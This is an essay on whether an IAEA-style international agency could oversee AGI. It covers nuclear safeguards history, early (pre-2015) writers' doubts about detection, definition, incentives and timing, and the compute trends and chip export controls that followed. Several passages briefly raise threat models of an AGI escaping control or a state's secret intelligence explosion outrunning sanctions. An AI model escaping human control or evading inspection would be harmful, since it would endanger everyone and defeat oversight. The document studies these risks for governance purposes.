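# An International Agency for AGI: Early Doubts and the AI Safety Institutes That Followed

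## What the nuclear agency does and what counts as oversight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some researchers, and some of the companies trying to build such systems, think no country can manage the risks alone. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), the political scientist Robert Trager gave two reasons. Harm from a powerful system that pursues the wrong aims would probably cross borders, and developers who compete on speed have an incentive to cut corners on safety. A law that binds one country's developers does little to reduce that incentive if developers elsewhere keep competing on speed.

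The remedy people most often suggest is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it to check that it isn't being diverted to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Governments have so far instead built AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, and a network that links them. Whether the institutes and their network provide oversight, or only a capacity to evaluate, depends on what oversight requires. States have spent almost seventy years learning what an international inspectorate can and cannot do. That experience is useful even if the technologies differ, though people disagree about how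 well the nuclear comparison fits AI.

### From declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA began work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations. Its system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use is called safeguards, and a state consents to it by signing an agreement with the agency. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons sign a "comprehensive" agreement. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), this covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. The terms are less strict for the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises, which list eligible facilities for the agency to choose from.

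The state then files an initial report on its nuclear material and keeps accounts from then on. It also hands over design information for each facility: the layout, the quantity and form of the material inside, and the material's route through the plant. For a new plant, this duty begins as soon as the state decides to build. Uranium in a mine or an ore mill is not subject to the full procedures, which start once the material is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel.

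Inspectors check whether the plant matches the state's declaration. They compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count fuel assemblies, and measure and sample material. They also install seals and cameras so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved anything. The IAEA's list of concealment methods to expect includes dummy fuel assemblies, falsified shipping records, and material borrowed from another facility during the inspection. In states that have also accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, inspectors can take environmental samples beyond the declared locations. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, they usually give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under the Protocol, but may give as little as two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site.

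The IAEA uses the results in its yearly judgement on each state, the last step of the cycle described in its *Safeguards explained*. Figures often do not match, mostly because of reporting errors. If the state's explanations do not resolve a mismatch, the agency can request a "special inspection", including at places the state never declared. Even when it finds no problems, the agency offers only "credible assurances", conceding that absolute assurance is impossible.

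Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when a state will not clear up a discrepancy. The inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the only penalties the agency can impose are cutting off its own technical aid, asking for the return of materials it supplied, and suspending the state's membership rights.

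### What eight kilograms means

Inspectors need a specific amount of material to check for, because "a weapons programme" is too vague to look for in a plant. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms. The agency calls this a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass. For highly enriched uranium, the equivalent is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

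The IAEA also estimates conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and other pure compounds, and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. Material with a shorter conversion time has to be checked more often.

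Suppose a plant stores and processes 100 kilograms of plutonium as oxide. Someone might remove 8 kilograms at once, and an inspector who came once a year could arrive months after it had been made into a bomb. Frequent visits, seals and cameras guard against that. Or someone might remove about 150 grams a week, which could pass for measurement error on any single day but adds up to about 8 kilograms in a year. To detect this, the inspector adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what is physically there. The inspector then checks whether any shortfall is too large to be explained by imprecise instruments.

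Money is part of the reason for choosing 8 kilograms. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for its own purposes. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that an advanced weapons programme could need as little as 3.5 kilograms for a bomb. So a skilled state could in principle divert enough to build one while staying under the threshold that sets the inspectors' schedule.

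### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Inspections in Iraq revealed a more serious weakness. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad, twice a year. The facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections, and inspectors saw the rest. Dimitri Perricos, who led the team, described an area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that Iraq did most of its secret development work there.

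The inspectors had accurately counted what Iraq showed them. On paper, the comprehensive agreement already covered undeclared material, but the IAEA acknowledges that in practice the system concentrated on what states declared. The main fix was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997 and which binds only the states that accept it.

The detective work went well in North Korea. The country declared a small amount of plutonium in May 1992 and said it had separated all of it in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from separating it, and the two did not match. In the IAEA's 1993 briefing to the Security Council, Hans Blix, then director general, compared them to two odd gloves, because there had to be more plutonium somewhere and more waste somewhere else. A few kilograms of plutonium are easy to hide because they take up no more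 room than a fist, but separating them leaves a lot of waste. Blix estimated about 200 cubic metres per kilogram, so one significant quantity would leave some 1,600 cubic metres, around two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool. Satellite pictures showed a likely waste site that the North Koreans were covering with earth and planting with trees. Early writers on AGI doubted that AI research would leave any trace as easy to find as this waste.

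The agency asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council, which called on it to comply. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that the Board suspended all technical aid except medical aid in June 1994, and that North Korea left the agency three days later. Under a deal with the United States, inspectors stayed to monitor a freeze until December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered them out. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency had known since 1992 that North Korea's declaration was wrong but could do very little about it.

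The current case is Iran, which the Board found in non-compliance in June 2025 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The Board delayed reporting this to the Security Council (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2026). That same June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Iran replied that the strikes had made safe access impossible. In November, inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites, and Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for (Francois Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

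The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and both hold a veto. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions when it did not. The agency followed the same article of its Statute both times, but the attitude of the Council's permanent members had changed.

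### The agency that states turned down

The veto problem was obvious from the start. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission with a plan meant to remove it. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. The plan was based on an earlier US government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Under that scheme, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would have owned facilities from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Baruch's speech also said that only the authority could do research on atomic explosives (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

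Ownership would have made inspection much simpler. If the authority alone may lawfully run dangerous plants, then a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands is itself a violation, which Baruch called "an unambiguous danger signal". An IAEA inspector at an enrichment plant has a harder job, because the plant is usually legal and the inspector has to determine where its product goes. Baruch also wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, for offences such as separating bomb material or interfering with the authority's work.

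The Baruch Plan failed. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working, so other countries would have had to accept inspection while the Americans were still armed. Trager notes that the Soviet Union would not agree to strict monitoring and sanctions. Its delegates also attacked international ownership as a denial of sovereignty. Better drafting might not have helped, because the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

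Eleven years later states set up the IAEA, whose Statute requires it to act with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Röhrlich concludes more generally that the nuclear order contains the instruments states were willing to accept, which were not the most foolproof ones available.

### Five powers

Comparing the authority Baruch wanted with the agency that exists suggests five powers by which to judge any body meant to control a dangerous technology.

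| Power | Baruch's authority (proposed) | The IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| To demand information | Yes, and it would have done its own research | Yes, through declarations, design information and records |
| To enter and test | Yes, and its own staff would have run the dangerous plants | Yes at declared sites; elsewhere a state can block it in practice |
| To set binding requirements | Yes, through licences | In part: accounting and reporting duties bind states that sign, but safety standards bind only the agency's own projects and states that ask for them |
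| To stop an activity | Yes, as owner or licensor | No; the Security Council can order a halt |
| To penalise | Yes, through penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | Loss of aid, supplied materials and membership rights; anything heavier is up to the Council and individual states |

Evaluating an AI model means measuring what it can do, how it behaves and how well its protections hold. This requires at most the first two powers, and neither if the developer invites the evaluator in. Oversight requires all five. A body that can test a model well but can't act on the result is in the IAEA's position in 1993, when it had found a discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration. Such a body can still help deter violations. The IAEA counts deterrence among the aims of safeguards because a state that expects early detection may not try to cheat, but this works only if somebody is likely to act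 on what is detected.

By this standard the IAEA alone does not exercise oversight either, but that is a better reason to let several bodies share the powers than to relax the standard. The agency relies on states and the Security Council to stop and punish violations. Together, the agency and the Council had all five powers when the Council was willing to act, as it was with Iran after 2006, but they lack the powers to stop and punish when a permanent member objects. An AI safety institute could likewise leave enforcement to a regulator or a court. Oversight would then depend on whether someone holds each power over a given developer, and whether the people who find a problem can reliably report it to those who can act.

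## What writers before 2015 said about regulating AGI internationally

Nuclear inspectors have two advantages: bomb material comes only from large, unusual plants, and the IAEA can say how much of it matters. The few people who wrote about controlling AGI before 2015 mostly doubted that AI would offer inspectors anything comparable. They included a law professor, an economist, a federal judge, several programmers who were trying to build AGI, and researchers at small institutes who thought AGI might wipe out humanity. Mainstream AI researchers were mostly unworried. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the long-term future of AI was sceptical overall about the danger, but thought the subject deserved more research.

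*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collected most of what this group had written. The survey began as an 82-page technical report in 2013, which Sotala called the first comprehensive survey of the field, and a physics journal published it in December 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that a proposal must do more than make some AGIs safe, because the unsafe ones could still do enormous damage. A single country outside an agreement might therefore defeat it.

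The International Atomic Energy Agency has never had to succeed every time. North Korea's bomb was a serious failure, but deterrence limits what one more nuclear state can do. The researchers Shulman and Armstrong made this point around 2010 in a comparison of nuclear and AI arms races. But an AGI that escaped control would threaten everyone at once.

### 1. Detection

*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) made the bluntest case that nobody could check whether countries were keeping a promise to give up dangerous AI research. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued ten years earlier that the world might have to give up research leading to machines it could not control. McGinnis wrote that a nuclear bomb depends on relatively few technologies and needs so much infrastructure that hardly any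 group except a state can build one. AI could be developed in many ways, including some not yet discovered, and the research "can be done in a garage". Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it. He thought a government would have trouble enforcing a ban even on its own residents.

The economist James Miller agreed in 2012 that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than a bomb. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that every nation would benefit from avoiding a dangerous race, but most might still break a treaty because they could easily hide it. A government that expects others to cheat also has less reason to comply.

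Shulman and Armstrong wrote that to catch cheating, inspectors would need "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" across the whole territory of every member state. IAEA inspectors mostly visit places that a government has listed for them. Inspectors for an AGI agreement would have to follow people and examine computers that hold commercial and military secrets. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it unlikely that voters or politicians would accept surveillance on this scale for AGI alone, although they noted that governments were already collecting more and more data for other reasons.

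McGinnis also claimed, citing Iran and North Korea, that international institutions cannot verify a ban on nuclear weapons. The nuclear record supports him less than he thought. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, but plutonium waste revealed North Korea's. Whether international regulation of AGI could be verified therefore depends a good deal on whether an AGI project would leave similar evidence.

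Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested briefly that even fairly modest surveillance could plausibly detect cutting-edge research, because such research tends to need major investment. They weakened the point a page later by repeating that AGI needs much less infrastructure than a nuclear bomb. Whether surveillance would detect AGI research depends partly on how much investment AGI requires, and in 2014 nobody knew. Their survey gives two estimates of the computing power of the human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put it at around 10^17 operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec at 10^14, a thousand times less.

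In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer in the world performed about 10^16 operations per second and the five-hundredth fastest about 10^13, measured in a slightly different unit from the brain estimates. If AGI needed as much computing power as Bostrom estimated for the brain, its builders would have needed a machine ten times as fast as the record holder, and someone would surely have noticed. On Moravec's estimate, a computer a hundredth as fast as the record holder would have been enough, and much easier to hide. A good enough algorithm might need less computing power than a brain, which would make the project easier still to hide.

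Hiding a project would also get easier over time. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Ten doublings take fifteen to twenty years and multiply the number by about a thousand. If the cost of computing falls at a similar rate, a machine that only a government can afford at the beginning of that period is within reach of a small company by the end. Looking for big projects would therefore work only for a while, unless somebody slowed the improvement of chips.

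The programmer Anthony Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster processors. He argued that anyone can write software, but making powerful chips takes huge investments, extremely precise machinery and large teams of specialists. He cited controls on nuclear fuel as a precedent. Building a crude bomb is fairly easy for someone who already has enough plutonium, and governments keep bombs rare by controlling the plutonium.

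Gwern Branwen developed the idea in much more detail in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly in 2012. Fewer than fourteen companies made most of the world's chips. About twenty manufacturers could make older chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could make the newest. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and a new one in Taiwan was going to cost more than $9 billion. These factories also need tens of megawatts of power, vast clean rooms and ultrapure water, so it would be difficult to build and run one in secret.

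Branwen argued that regulation would achieve its aim of slowing progress even if it drove production into smaller factories, because chipmaking depends so heavily on economies of scale that small factories would make chips more expensive. Branwen also found the nuclear precedent encouraging. Early in the nuclear age, people had expected bombs to spread almost everywhere, but sixty-seven years after Hiroshima Branwen counted only eight nuclear states. Keeping up with Moore's law also requires a country to build a more difficult and expensive factory every few years, whereas a nuclear state can stop at a few crude bombs, as North Korea more or less did at first.

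It is less clear how much limits on chips would do about AGI. Branwen mainly wanted to delay brain emulation, which would take enormous computing power to copy a human brain into a computer and run it there. Slower chips might give programmers time to write an AGI from scratch first, if they found an efficient way to do it. Limits on chips would also make computing more expensive for everyone, including people in poor countries. Branwen did not expect China to join, because the Chinese government's chief mandate was economic growth and it saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

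Even so, I would not want to leave the garage argument standing on its own.

Of the replies made in this period, the one about chip factories gave inspectors the easiest target to find, because the factories are large, few and hard to hide. The argument became stronger when developers began training their largest models in a small number of huge data centres.

### 2. Definition

Even inspectors who could enter every building and read every hard disk would have to know which programs to worry about. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought nobody could tell them. The two were developing an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, and they believed that AGI is different in kind from "narrow" AI, which does one sort of job. But they did not see how to turn that difference into a test that a government could write into law.

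They asked how intelligent a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before an official should ban it. The line between AGI and narrow AI was blurred even in OpenCog, whose learning modules also worked as narrow AI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards human-level AI but reached no definite conclusions. An earlier workshop, with funding from the US Navy's research office, had achieved even less.

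Enforcement would be just as awkward. Goertzel and Pitt asked who would stop a hedge fund programmer from slipping in a better machine-learning routine if a government banned AI trading systems and allowed only simple statistics. Monitoring software on every computer would not solve this, because its designers would need to know what dangerous code looks like, which is hard before anyone has written any.

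McGinnis saw the same difficulty in Joy's suggestion that scientists swear a kind of Hippocratic oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity. He thought many would refuse and governments would not let others keep their word. Even those who sincerely wanted to keep the oath would struggle, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will matter in the long run.

Regulating AGI differs sharply from nuclear safeguards, where everyone can weigh plutonium and get the same answer. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since countries gave up the weapons but kept the research that produces vaccines. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy treat even this as a poor model for AGI because no clear line separates safe AGI research from dangerous AGI research.

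Goertzel and Pitt had a stake in this, because a workable legal definition might have covered their own project. But nobody at the time produced the test they said was missing. Those who replied looked for ways to regulate AGI without one. One way is to limit chip production, because officials can count factories without classifying programs, though the limits also affect weather forecasters and video-game makers.

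The other way is to let people judge case by case. Yampolskiy and a co-author proposed review boards for AGI research, modelled on the boards that oversee medical and social research at universities. If a board found a project relevant to AGI, it could respond with anything from closer supervision or less funding to a complete ban. It would also encourage safety research. University boards manage without an exact definition of harm, so the idea has some merit. But researchers have to submit their plans to those boards, whereas governments that distrust each other could use a vague standard to insist that their own projects are harmless.

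### 3. Incentives

McGinnis thought countries would not sign a treaty regulating AI, and that the United States would be foolish to hold back alone. He argued that if it gave up AI, "rogue nations" would have more reason to pursue it, and the world would lose the protection of the country he considered best able to keep the peace. The philosopher David Chalmers heard a similar argument at West Point, the US Army's academy. When he asked whether the military might try to prevent human-level AI, the consensus among cadets and staff was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes the story at length.

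Shulman and Armstrong explained why coming second might be so bad in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and research speeds up enormously. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, years apart even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project. If AI made research twenty times faster, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old pace, which might be enough for the leader to disarm its nuclear rivals safely.

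Hurrying also raises the chance of an accident, which would harm everyone, while only the winner gains from winning. A hypothetical example shows how much leaders' beliefs matter. Two rival states have equal chances of building AGI first, and winning is worth 100 points. If both are careful, there is no risk of disaster. If one rushes, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent risk of a disaster in which nobody wins. If both rush, their chances are equal again and the risk is 20 per cent. The table gives the average result for one of the two states.

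| What happens | Disaster costs 200, losing costs nothing | Disaster costs 250, losing costs nothing | Disaster costs 250, losing costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only this state rushes | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Only the rival rushes | −2 | −7 | −79 |
| Both rush | 0 | −10 | −50 |

In the first column, a state does better by rushing no matter what its rival does, so both rush and end up with 0 when they could have had 50. In the second column, leaders think a disaster would be somewhat worse, so a state does better by being careful no matter what its rival does. The last column adds the West Point view that losing to a rival is a calamity in itself, which makes rushing the better choice again.

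Carl Shulman replied to the incentives argument by suggesting that AGI could be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than they usually do. He and Armstrong argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because merely developing AI put all of them at risk. McGinnis thought fears of AI threatening humanity were overblown. Much of the disagreement about treaties was therefore a disagreement about the technology, which diplomatic history could not settle.

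The pessimists had some historical support. Tomasik cited the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. On the other side, Tomasik pointed to bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. These examples are less reassuring because the weapons were not as useful as AGI promised to be. Shulman and Armstrong themselves expected AI's economic and humanitarian benefits to make it very hard to win support for restrictions.

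Mark Gubrud, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy credit with introducing the term AGI, expected automation to make cooperation harder, because countries that can produce everything at home need each other less. Miller feared that a country losing the AGI race might launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner, even knowing that retaliation would kill most of its own people. He thought companies faced the same pressure, with each developer taking more risks on the grounds that somebody else would take them anyway.

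Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came out too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to consider. It gave another reason to prefer collaboration, that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik was not sure how much this mattered, because rival teams would also not share how to make AI more capable, so secrecy might delay the danger as well as the means of controlling it.

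Shulman proposed using machines as inspectors. Governments resist inspections partly because human inspectors see things that have nothing to do with the treaty. A machine could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but be able to report only violations. It could also sift far more surveillance data than people can. Goertzel, who doubted that governments could monitor AGI, went further and proposed a global "AI nanny" that would delay more powerful systems until people understood them better.

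But both sides would have to trust the machine. Each would want proof that its rival had not tampered with it, and producing that proof looks about as hard as the original inspection problem. The more ambitious versions would also require someone to build a capable and trustworthy AI before the treaty meant to keep AI safe could work. Shulman and Armstrong described a less comfortable route to the same end, which might buy time but would hardly amount to a treaty. Early AI systems would give some powers a decisive advantage, and those powers would then enforce safety rules on everyone else.

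They also noticed that punishment might come too late. If a country breaks a nuclear agreement, others can impose sanctions afterwards, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might soon be strong enough to ignore sanctions. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the violator before it became too powerful to stop, and nobody could say how long they would have.

### 4. Timing

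Goertzel and Pitt expected an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would make human-level AI look like a real prospect to politicians and the public, much as the Soviet satellite convinced Americans almost overnight that they were in a space race. They argued that governments were unlikely to act before then because AI was already useful and the danger was speculative. They found it hard to imagine the US government forcing people back to the search engines of 1997 on the grounds that better ones were a step towards AGI.

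After the Sputnik moment, politicians would take the danger seriously, but by then the technology would be advancing quickly and its benefits would be obvious. Some countries might want a ban while others pressed ahead. Negotiating an agreement would take years, and AGI might be developed sooner. For comparison, the IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, and its Board took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol.

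Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception. If the demonstration they called an "AGI Sputnik" turned out to be misleading, and severe technical obstacles still remained before AGI, countries might have time to set up treaties like the nuclear ones. Their argument therefore depends on a guess about how long AGI would take to follow the demonstration. Two years would be too short for almost any treaty, while fifteen might be enough, although even treaties negotiated over that long can be weak.

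Tomasik argued for starting early, because governments that thought about AGI decades ahead would be less likely to panic and more likely to cooperate. They would have time to see whether negotiations worked before they fell far behind, and a country gave up little by waiting while most AI research was still public. A friend had warned him that talking about an arms race might start one sooner. Tomasik took the worry seriously but thought the risk was small because powerful AI was already common in popular films.

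Early proposals to regulate AGI struggled to find an audience because most experts in 2014 did not regard it as a serious threat. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that regulation was unlikely in the near future. They expected more rules for particular uses of AI, such as high-frequency trading, but doubted that these would lead to controls on basic research. The federal judge Richard Posner thought that dedicated efforts to deal with AGI could wait while people gathered more information. Waiting is sensible if the warning comes long before the danger, but Goertzel and Pitt argued that it might not.

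### Review boards, agencies and Wilson's treaty

Most proposals of the period were short. Posner wanted a US law under which a federal board would review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. The board would have had power only in the United States. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, called for international regulation to ensure that AGIs would value the long-term well-being of humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that he did not go into much detail.

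The sociologist James Hughes wanted governments to treat AGI like earlier technologies, with a state agency in charge in each country and global cooperation between the agencies. He opposed outlawing it because the work would move elsewhere. Hughes admitted that no global institution could yet prevent determined research, but he expected strong ones to develop within a couple of decades. He also thought that no global body would win support if it tried to deny new technologies to developing countries, which had also demanded access to technology as part of the nuclear bargain.

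The most detailed plan came from Grant Wilson, who wrote for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* covered bioengineering and nanotechnology as well as AI. According to GCRI, it was the institute's first study to be accepted by a peer-reviewed journal. In a popular article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (2012), Wilson joked about releasing a mongoose on a snake and then having to deal with the mongoose, to illustrate the general worry that powerful remedies can create new problems.

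Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a treaty proposed by Wilson, under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other line of research. If they agreed there was, member states would have to regulate the research, and might have to prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also proposed organisations to oversee researchers' ethics, ways of monitoring the abuse of dangerous technologies, and a mechanism for overseeing scientific publications.

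This design addresses some of the objections better than a simple ban. The experts could revise their view of what was dangerous as the technology changed, so the treaty would not need a permanent definition of AGI. Because states would already have accepted the duty to act, an AGI Sputnik would require a decision by the experts rather than new negotiations. "Reasonable concern" is also a much lower standard than proof of harm, which matters if the harm might be irreversible.

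The treaty's weak point is its reliance on experts agreeing. Most AI specialists were sceptical about AGI risk when Wilson was writing, so a representative panel would probably have found no reasonable concern. Governments would also fight over who sat on the panel. Detection and incentives would remain problems, because the experts would judge a field of research while each state policed its own laboratories. Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary includes no penalty for a government that ignored the panel's finding. The treaty would supply two of the five powers that oversight requires, binding requirements and a way to order a halt, but it would rely on governments to enforce the halt against their own researchers.

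In the version of *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered where such a treaty might come from. They looked at the United Nations Environment Programme, which had helped to found the main scientific panel on climate change and had expertise in most of the relevant fields, but AI seemed to fall outside its mandate. They wrote that the best option was perhaps a new international body to explore the benefits, risks and ethics of emerging technologies, which is closer to a climate panel than to an inspectorate.

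None of these writers seems to have proposed an IAEA for AI by name, though they had already suggested parts of the later proposal. Shulman and Armstrong came close when they asked whether agreements like those for nuclear technology could restrain an AI arms race. Berglas borrowed the idea of controlling nuclear fuel, and Gubrud, writing in 1997 about nanotechnology and AI, wanted nations to give up some sovereignty so that inspectors could verify arms-control agreements.

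### What the sceptics rejected

Not all of these writers thought international control was hopeless. Their positions differed a good deal, depending on whether they were discussing a ban, milder regulation or verification.

| Writer | A ban on AGI research | Regulation short of a ban | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis | Rejected it as ineffective and harmful | Rejected heavy regulation; wanted government grants for safe AI | Thought it unworkable |
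| Shulman and Armstrong | Thought it would take strong evidence of very high near-term risk | Saw great benefits in an agreement that avoided a race | Expected it to be very intrusive, though early AI might help |
| Goertzel and Pitt | Thought it very unlikely, and feared that a failed one would make things worse | Doubted that governments would slow research; preferred to guide it | Thought it next to impossible after an AGI Sputnik |
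| Hughes | Rejected it | Favoured national agencies and global cooperation | Thought global institutions were still too weak |
| Wilson | Accepted a temporary one if experts were concerned enough | Favoured it, through a treaty | Wanted monitoring for abuse |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Rejected permanent abandonment as unworkable | Supported it in general | Thought large projects might be detectable |

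McGinnis is the only one in the table who rejected all three, but he still wanted the government involved. He proposed that panels of scientists award public grants for "friendly" AI, much as the National Institutes of Health funds medical research. The programme would start small and expand if it worked. He hoped that safe AI would keep a head start and help contain other kinds. Goertzel and Pitt were mostly predicting what governments would do, not arguing that they should do nothing.

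Sotala and Yampolskiy knew all of these objections and added two more. Companies and other interest groups would lobby to bend the rules in their favour, and researchers who did not believe in the danger might obey the letter of the law while ignoring its purpose. Yet they described themselves as "generally supportive of regulation" and listed it among the five most promising approaches for the medium term. One reason was that countries had managed to regulate many other technologies internationally. More importantly, the two writers considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, so regulation seemed worth attempting even to someone who doubted it would work. They admitted they did not know what kind of regulation would be most effective.

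## How the idea of an AI agency returned, 2015 to 2023

When Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey, nobody knew whether AGI would require a building full of computers or one good machine. Nine years later that was still unknown, but it was clear that developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, took more hardware than a garage could hold.

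Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. They call the computing power involved "compute" and measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation.

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Its makers trained it in under a week on two graphics cards sold for video games, so a garage like McGinnis's would have been enough. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, some 600,000 times as much. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM (2022), on 6,144 of its own specialised chips. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4 (2023), but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 40 million times as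 much as AlexNet.

By a rough calculation, a run of that last size would take one Nvidia A100, a standard training chip of the time, more than 5,000 years. The chip performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Finishing in three months would take about 21,000 chips, which at 400 watts each would draw over 8 megawatts, not counting cooling. The owner has to order the chips, find a building and sign a contract for the electricity, all of which other people will know about.

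Few companies could supply the chips. Nvidia designed most of those used for training outside Google, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Branwen had counted five manufacturers able to make the newest chips; by 2022 there were three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

So the detection objection had lost much of its force, at least for the largest projects, but it had not gone away. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, much faster than it would from Moore's law alone. If this continues, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six.

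### The export controls of October 2022

The US government was the first to make serious use of this bottleneck, though not with an agency in mind. On 7 October 2022 its Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The stated aim was to keep China from using them to modernise its armed forces. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American software or technology, so their reach is nearly global.

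The department restricted chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because training depends on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 met both, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia was soon selling China the A800, a nearly identical chip with the link speed cut to 400. A year later, the department dropped the link-speed test, so the restrictions covered the A800 too.

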